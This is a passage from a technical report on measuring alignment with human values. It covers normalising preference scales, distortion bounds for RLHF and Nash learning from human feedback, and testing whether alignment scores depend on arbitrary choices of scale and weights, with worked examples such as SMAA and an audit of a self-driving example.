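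Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any method of this kind that equalises ratings separately for each decision can produce cycles, in which it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. They recommend equalising across all the decisions a person might face, but admit that this is much harder in practice. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson objects that equal variance can still prescribe a series of choices that every theory under consideration rates as worse than the opposite choices.

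**Equal total points** gives each person the same number of points to divide among the options, as a points budget does for values. Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, defends this method for moral theories by analogy with democratic voting, where everyone has the same number of votes. Leicht discusses a case like the following, in which each person has 100 points.

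| Plan | Resident X | Resident Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 33 | 34 |
| b | 1 | 32 | 33 |
| c | 1 | 32 | 33 |
| d | 97 | 3 | 100 |

X wants plan d, and Y wants any plan except d. Plan d wins easily because X can concentrate her points on it, while Y has to spread hers over the other three plans. It would take four people like Y to outweigh one like X. If both people's scores have equal variance, the gap between a and d is 2.31 for X and 2.36 for Y, so their influence is almost the same. Leicht replies that someone who specifically wants one thing should have more say over whether it happens, and that Y has more influence on which plan comes second. This defence is reasonable if the points measure how much people want each plan, but here X and Y differ mainly in whether they have one favourite or one plan to avoid.

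Equal totals also require a true zero. If someone rates two plans 0 and 1, rescaling the ratings to a total of 100 gives 0 and 100. An interval scale permits adding 10 to both ratings, but they then rescale to 47.6 and 52.4, and the person loses most of their influence. Splitting one plan into two nearly identical ones can also change the result, because its supporters must divide their points. Leicht proposes counting each half of a split option only half as much towards the total, which works if everyone agrees on which options are halves.

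People who know how the calculation works can also tactically give all their points to one plan. Leicht argues that this does not matter for moral theories, which have no motive to misrepresent anything, but residents do have such a motive. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by a collaborator of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, any normalisation that respects unanimous preferences can be manipulated by lying unless it makes someone a dictator.

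Like fixing everyone's worst and best scores at -1 and 1, all three methods give each person equal influence, but none measures who has more at stake. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that someone might equalise scales for fairness even if some people's preferences are truly stronger than others'.

### How much welfare a ranking can cost

A council that has only rankings can still measure how much welfare it might lose by relying on them. *Distortion* is the highest average welfare of any option divided by the average welfare of the option the council's method selects, in the worst case that fits the rankings. It treats welfare as comparable between people but unknown.

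Suppose 51 of 100 residents prefer plan A to plan B, 49 prefer B, and each person's welfare from the two plans adds up to 1. A majority vote selects A. In the worst case, the 51 are almost indifferent and get about 0.5 from either plan, while the 49 get 1 from B and nothing from A. A produces about 25.5 units of welfare and B about 74.5, which is 2.9 times as much, so the distortion is about 2.9. If people's welfare did not have to add up to the same total, the majority's welfare from A could be as small as we like, and distortion would have no upper limit.

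Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply the idea to training language models on comparisons by many different users. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with differences in utility multiplied by a number β. A higher β means that people choose the better response more reliably. If each user makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

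(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible responses. This is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10. More reliable choices make the problem worse, because it is the noise in people's choices that reveals how strongly they feel.

A population like the one in Gölz and colleagues' proof shows where the loss comes from. Let β be 5. For 20 per cent of users, response a is worth 1 and every other response is worth 0. For the other 80 per cent, a is worth 0 and every other response is worth 0.1. The minority almost always chooses a, and the majority chooses it 38 per cent of the time, so a wins 0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 = 50 per cent of its comparisons. Every other response also wins half of its comparisons. The comparisons therefore do not distinguish a from the other responses, although its average utility is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08.

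*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a random mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback instead fits a single reward to everyone's choices, as if they came from one user. For large β, its worst-case distortion is at least about β, twice the minimum. Developers usually keep the trained model close to the original one, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The single reward cannot fit every comparison in a mixed population, so it fits the most common ones best. These may involve responses that the trained model can rarely give. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion in this analysis.

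These are worst cases, and ordinary populations may lose much less. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) simulated one comparison per person from real ratings of four coffees. Under Nash learning, the group that fared worst had an average distortion of 1.28.

### Keeping several value systems

Some of the loss comes from treating all users alike. Brodkey and colleagues describe two equally common types of user and two responses, where each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed mixture of the responses gives an average welfare of 0.5, but a system that knows each user's type can give everyone 1. Their algorithm learns one policy that depends on the user's groups, which may overlap. With enough data, its distortion bound for every group is as good as the best possible bound for the whole population.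 In the coffee experiment, it lowered the worst group's distortion from 1.28 to 1.08.

Brodkey and colleagues need to know the groups in advance. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, in their work with Vamplew, instead find the groups from people's preferences. They judge the resulting value systems, one for each group, by two measures. *Representativeness* is the average share of pairs of options that a person and her group's value system rank the same way. *Conciseness* is the share of pairs that the two most similar groups rank differently.

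Suppose five residents rank three plans x, y, z, one ranks them y, x, z, and four rank them z, y, x.

| Value systems | Representativeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| One: x, y, z | 0.57 | – |
| Two: x, y, z and z, y, x | 0.97 | 1 |
| Three: one for each ranking | 1 | 0.33 |

A second value system greatly improves the fit, but a third adds little and differs from the first on only one of the three pairs of plans. Both measures count only which pairs people rank differently, so they do not depend on anyone's unit or zero. However, their results can change with the pairs the researcher includes, and they count a disagreement about a trivial choice as much as one about a serious choice.

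Separate value systems are most useful when decisions can differ from person to person, as in a route planner or a chatbot. The speed limit on a town's main street, however, applies to everyone. The council can still score each plan for the street separately for each group. If the same plan comes first for every group, the council can adopt it without comparing one group's scale with another's. Otherwise, it has to weigh the groups' interests against each other. Lera-Leri and colleagues would face the same problem in their planned extension, which would find a consensus within each community and then combine the communities' value systems into one.

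## Testing whether a score depends on an arbitrary choice of scale

An alignment score that reaches a council depends on how one person coded the grades, another set the weights and a third combined the residents' answers. A conclusion drawn from the score is meaningful only if it holds under every admissible change to these choices. Anyone with the inputs can find out which conclusions depend on the choices by changing them and recalculating the score.

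### The procedure

1. Write down the exact conclusion, such as "rule A is better aligned than rule B" or "A's lead over B is half of B's lead over C".
2. List every input, and what the evidence shows about its scale.
3. Transform each scale separately, in every way that its type allows.
4. Recompute the score, and keep the conclusion only if it never changes.

| Input | Evidence about its scale | Changes to try |
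|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Grades such as poor, fair and good | Any codes in the same order, chosen separately for each value unless the grades mean the same for all values |
| Satisfaction | Judgments of differences that add up | x → ax + b, with separate constants for each value |
| Importance | A ranking of the values | Any weights in the same order |
| Importance | Swing or trade-off answers | None, except to match a change in the unit of satisfaction |
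| Probabilities | Estimates from data | No change of scale, but any figure within the margin of error |
| Different people's scores | Nothing that links their scales | A separate unit and zero for each person |

Swing and trade-off weights depend on the units used to measure satisfaction, so a tester who doubles the satisfaction numbers for safety must also halve safety's weight. Otherwise the test can reject a sound conclusion.

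A conclusion can pass this test and still be of little use. *Meaningful, Useful and legitimate information* (Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2023) describes an air-quality index that equals the highest of four pollutant readings. Today's readings are 3, 5, 8 and 6, so the index is 8. One policy would bring all four to 7, and another would bring them to 1, 2, 8 and 1. The first policy has the better index under any order-preserving recoding applied to all four readings, although the second nearly eliminates three of the pollutants. Roberts and Tsoukiàs consider an average more useful for comparing the policies, even though it is meaningless for such data. Using that average safely would require better measurements.

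### Proof for simple formulas, sampling for complex ones

For a simple formula, the tester can substitute the transformed scales and see what cancels. Take a weighted sum, and let d1 to dn be option X's leads over option Y in satisfaction of each value. If each value's satisfaction changes from u to au + b, with separate constants, X's total lead becomes

w1a1d1 + w2a2d2 + … + wnandn.

The b terms cancel, but the a terms remain. If X is ahead on one value and behind on another, a large enough a for the second value gives X the lower total. So if the weights are positive but not tied to the units of satisfaction, a weighted sum can establish that X scores higher than Y only when X dominates Y.

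A simulation with hundreds of agents may be too complex for a proof, but a computer can test it by applying random transformations to the scale. For four ordinal grades, the computer draws four random numbers, sorts them and uses them as the codes. For an interval scale, it draws a random zero and a random positive unit, preferably over several powers of ten.

For example, the inspector at the start of the report gave rule A safety grades of 1, 4 and 4, and rule B grades of 2, 3 and 3. A has the higher mean whenever twice the gap between the top two grades exceeds the gap between the bottom two. If the computer draws the codes uniformly, A has the higher mean in two thirds of draws, and B has it in about 333 of a thousand. The two thirds is not evidence for A, because another way of drawing the codes would give another fraction.

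Sampling can show that a conclusion depends on the choice of codes, but it cannot prove that the conclusion holds for all of them. If a conclusion fails in one draw in a thousand, a thousand draws have a 37 per cent chance of missing every failure. The tester should add extreme codes that put almost all the distance into one gap between grades. When the score is an average of the codes, checking for stochastic dominance shows whether a comparison holds under every order-preserving choice of codes, without sampling.

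### Auditing a driving example

Barez and Torr use a self-driving car with three possible states to illustrate their degree of alignment: Safe, Unsafe and Accident. Under the norm "always drive slow", the car stays in Safe, so its degree of alignment with safety is 0. Under "drive fast when safe", it can move from Safe to Unsafe, which scores -0.2, and from there to Accident, which scores -0.4. They report an average of about -0.22 over four possible paths and conclude that driving slowly is better aligned with safety.

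The paper gives no source for 0.2 and 0.4. Suppose we know only that Safe is better than Unsafe and Unsafe is better than Accident, and we treat preferences as differences in satisfaction. Staying in Safe scores 0 whatever numbers we assign to the states, as long as they keep this ranking. A path that starts in Safe cannot end in a better state, so its mean is never positive, and the path to an accident always has a negative mean. If all four paths start in Safe, as the one described in the paper does, the ranking of the states alone determines the order of the two norms.

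The size of the score depends on the choice of scale. Barez and Torr don't list the four paths, so readers cannot recompute the score exactly. One guess is Safe to Safe, Safe to Unsafe, Safe to Unsafe to Accident, and Unsafe to Accident. The means of these paths are 0, -0.2, -0.3 and -0.4, which average -0.225. With these paths, the score is -0.375 times the sum of the drops from Safe to Unsafe and from Unsafe to Accident. That sum can be anything up to 1, so the same ranking of states is compatible with any negative score down to -0.375.

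This matters once there is a second value, and Barez and Torr suggest adding efficiency. Suppose driving fast scores 0.2 on efficiency and driving slowly scores 0. With a safety score of -0.22, driving fast averages -0.01 over the two values, so driving slowly scores higher overall. If the drops were 0.1 and 0.3 instead, the safety score on the guessed paths would be -0.15, the average would be 0.025, and driving fast would score higher.

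The 0 for driving slowly is also easy to misread. Barez and Torr describe 1 as complete alignment and -1 as complete misalignment, so a 0 seems to rate the safety of an always-safe car as neutral. But the formula measures change, so a safe car with no room to improve scores 0, as would a wrecked car that stays wrecked.

Another choice to test is how to treat probabilities. In the example, driving slowly keeps a safe car safe with probability 0.9, and Barez and Torr don't say what happens otherwise. Driving fast takes the car from Safe to Unsafe with probability 0.8, and from Unsafe to Accident with probability 0.6. After two steps, a slow car is still safe with probability at least 0.81 and has crashed with probability at most 0.19. If accidents are permanent, a car that drives fast throughout is safe with probability at most 0.36 and has crashed with probability at least 0.48. The slow norm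 therefore has the higher expected satisfaction under every coding that respects the ranking, whatever the missing probabilities are, though its own score may now be slightly negative.

An audit should also check signs. One passage in the paper defines a positive preference as favouring the first of two states, but the example treats it as favouring the second. Following the passage's definition would give driving fast a score of +0.22 and reverse the ranking.

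### Score ranges and winning shares

Suppose now that the satisfaction scores are sound and only the weights are uncertain. In the running example, A = (0.9, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 1), and people ranked v1 above v2 above v3. A scores 0.9w1 and B scores w2 + w3, which is 1 − w1. Under this ranking, w1 can be anything from 1/3 to 1.

| | Lowest | Highest | Share of weightings in which it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
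| A's score | 0.30 | 0.90 | 67% |
| B's score | 0 | 0.67 | 33% |
| A's lead over B | -0.37 | 0.90 | – |

The range of A's lead over B is more informative than the separate ranges of their scores. If B were (0.5, 0.3, 0), its scores would run from 0.27 to 0.50 and overlap with A's. But A would still win under every permitted weighting, by between 0.03 and 0.40, because the weights that lower A's score also lower B's. For weighted sums, these limits always occur at the extreme weightings from the partial-sum test, so three calculations are enough here.

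The winning share takes a little geometry. All sets of three weights that sum to 1 form a triangle, with one corner for each value. A wins when w1 exceeds t = 10/19, or about 0.526. The weightings in which one particular value exceeds t form a smaller triangle at that value's corner, with sides 1 − t times as long and therefore (1 − t)² of the area. No two weights can both exceed one half, so the three small triangles don't overlap. The largest weight exceeds t in

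3(1 − t)² = 3 × (9/19)² = 243/361 ≈ 0.67

of the whole triangle. Sorting the weights from largest to smallest doesn't change the largest one, so the share is the same among weightings that respect the ranking.

This treats all weightings as equally likely, but what counts as equally likely depends on how we describe the weightings. We could instead describe them by the ratios w2/w1 and w3/w1, and treat all permitted pairs of ratios as equally likely. A wins when the two ratios add up to less than 0.9, which is only 40.5 per cent of cases. We get the same 40.5 per cent if we draw a random number from 0 to 100 for each value, then sort and rescale the numbers. So A wins under most weightings by the first description but only a minority by the second, although the evidence about what people want is the same.

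A winning share should therefore be reported with the distribution used to calculate it, but the cut-off does not depend on a distribution. The consultant can tell the council that A wins if v1 should get more than about 53 per cent of the weight, given the ranges of satisfaction, and then ask residents about trade-offs near that point.

### Small changes and worst cases

Many analysts test only weights close to the ones they chose. *HugSelect* (2026), a tool for choosing among AI models, varies its weights by 20 per cent in either direction. If the weights in the running example were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, such changes would never bring w1 below about 0.61, and A would always win. This would show that the choice is stable near those weights, but not that the ranking of values supports it. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) rescores three AI systems with experts' importance weights and finds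 the same headline order as without weights. This tests only one alternative weighting, and the paper cautions that different experts may apply the weights with different strictness.

Another approach is to calculate the smallest change in weights that would put each option first, as *From Outranking Flow Scores to Linear Programs* (2026) does. In its example, a change of 1.25 per cent is enough to reverse the order of Stockholm and Hong Kong. Testing the weights alone would miss that an analyst could put any of the cities first without changing the weights, by choosing different functions to convert gaps in performance into degrees of preference.

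Some methods choose the option with the best worst case. EPFL's *A New Paradigm for Multicriteria Decision Making* divides each option's score by the best available score and recommends the option whose lowest ratio, across all allowed weights, is highest. With the ranked weights, A's lowest ratio is 0.3/0.67 = 0.45 and B's is 0, so A is the safer choice. But adding 10 to both options' satisfaction of v1, which an interval scale allows, raises the lowest ratios to 0.908 for A and 0.917 for B, and the recommendation switches to B. Comparing the largest possible shortfalls avoids this, because differences don't depend on where the scale's zero is. A's largest shortfall is 0.37 and B's is 0.90 both before and after the change, so A remains the safer choice.

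### Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis

With many options and values, a computer can estimate winning shares by sampling. *SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) introduced stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), which takes each option and finds the valuations that would make it the best. The computer draws a set of weights, along with satisfaction scores if these are uncertain too, ranks the options, and repeats the process many times.

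The *rank acceptability index* is the share of draws in which an option takes a given place. The *pairwise winning index* is the share in which it beats a particular rival. With only two options, A's 67 per cent is both its acceptability index for first place and its winning index against B. SMAA also reports an option's *central weight vector*, the average of the weights that put it first. This is (0.68, 0.24, 0.08) for A and (0.46, 0.36, 0.18) for B, if all weightings that respect the ranking are equally likely. A council may find it easier to choose the vector closer to its own view than to invent weights. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) explains that the *confidence factor* is the probability that an option comes first at its central weights. It is below 1 only if the satisfaction scores are uncertain.

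*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) uses SMAA to replace a single league table of countries with the probability that each country takes each place. A variant, SMAA-O, accepts ordinal measurements. Lahdelma, Salminen and Hokkanen used it in *Locating a waste treatment facility by using stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis*, where they had only ordinal measurements for a site near Lappeenranta in Finland and no information about preferences. SMAA-O converts the ranks into cardinal data, so the probabilities depend on the conversion as well as on the ranks, as with the inspector's two thirds.

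Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023), in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, point out that SMAA usually gives all sampled weights the same probability, which need not be right. They ask people to compare whole options instead. A definite preference rules out every weighting that contradicts it. Suppose a resident definitely prefers full satisfaction of v1 alone to full satisfaction of v2 and half satisfaction of v3. This rules out one seventh of the weightings that respect the ranking. The excluded weightings all favoured B, so A's share rises from 67 to 79 per cent.

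Tentative preferences, such as "I have a certain tendency to prefer a to b", change the probabilities of different weights without ruling any out. Arcidiacono and colleagues use the person's comparisons to find a reference set of weights, then give other weights less probability the further they are from it. They choose the probabilities that make the stated preferences as likely as possible. This replaces an arbitrary distribution with one that depends partly on evidence, although the analyst still chooses how to measure distance.

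### Searching the weights for the highest and lowest scores

*Unweighted ranking for value-based decision making with uncertainty* (López-García, Criado and Such, 2026) presents a method, Rankzzy, that is meant to remove the bias of whoever fixes the weights. Rankzzy finds the lowest and highest scores that each option can get within a permitted set of weights. It then combines the two scores using a parameter ν, which ranges from 0 (only the lowest score counts) to 1 (only the highest counts). Weights and satisfaction are represented as *fuzzy numbers*, which are ranges with gradual edges.

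In one example, a university considers fairness and cost when choosing between multiple-choice and open-answer exams. Seven per cent of academics call multiple-choice exams fair, compared with 79 per cent for open-answer exams. The open-answer exam scores higher, 1.457 to 1.018.

Stakeholders still have to set limits on the weights, and these limits can decide the result. If we take the middle of each fuzzy satisfaction score, the open-answer exam wins when fairness has more than about 54 per cent of the weight. The stakeholders wanted fairness to have a major role, and their limits keep its weight at 60 per cent or more. *A multi-criteria decision support system to evaluate the effectiveness of training courses* (2024), which uses an earlier method of this type, warns against high upper limits because a very large weight on one criterion has much the same effect as ignoring another.

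The search also doesn't test the balance between fairness and cost. Fuzzy weights only have to sum to approximately 1, so the algorithm finds each exam's lowest score by setting both weights to their lower limits, and its highest score by setting both to their upper limits. If the weights had to sum to exactly 1, raising one would mean lowering the other.

The calculation also converts the survey answers "unfair", "neutral" and "fair" into evenly spaced fuzzy numbers, although the survey establishes only their order. And it gives the multiple-choice exam the higher score on cost, even though that exam takes roughly 2.5 to 3.6 hours and the open-answer exam takes 0.8 to 1.5. Correcting the cost score would change the published scores and make the open-answer exam better on both values, so no weights would be needed to rank it first.

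López-García and colleagues tested the method on random problems. The slowest, with 50 options and 40 values, took 34.19 seconds. They also compared its rankings with those of TOPSIS, an established method that ranks options by their distance from an ideal and from a worst case. Over 50 experiments, the median rank correlation was above 0.745 for three of the four averaging formulas, so with those formulas the two methods ordered at least 87 per cent of pairs of options the same way in a typical experiment. This is evidence that the methods produce similar rankings, but it doesn't show that either one reflects what people value.

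Combining the lowest and highest scores can also obscure a disagreement that the winning share shows. With ordinary weights in the running example, A's scores run from 0.30 to 0.90 and B's from 0 to 0.67. A's lowest and highest scores are both above B's, so a weighted average of the two ranks A first for every ν, even though B wins whenever v1 has less than about 53 per cent of the weight.
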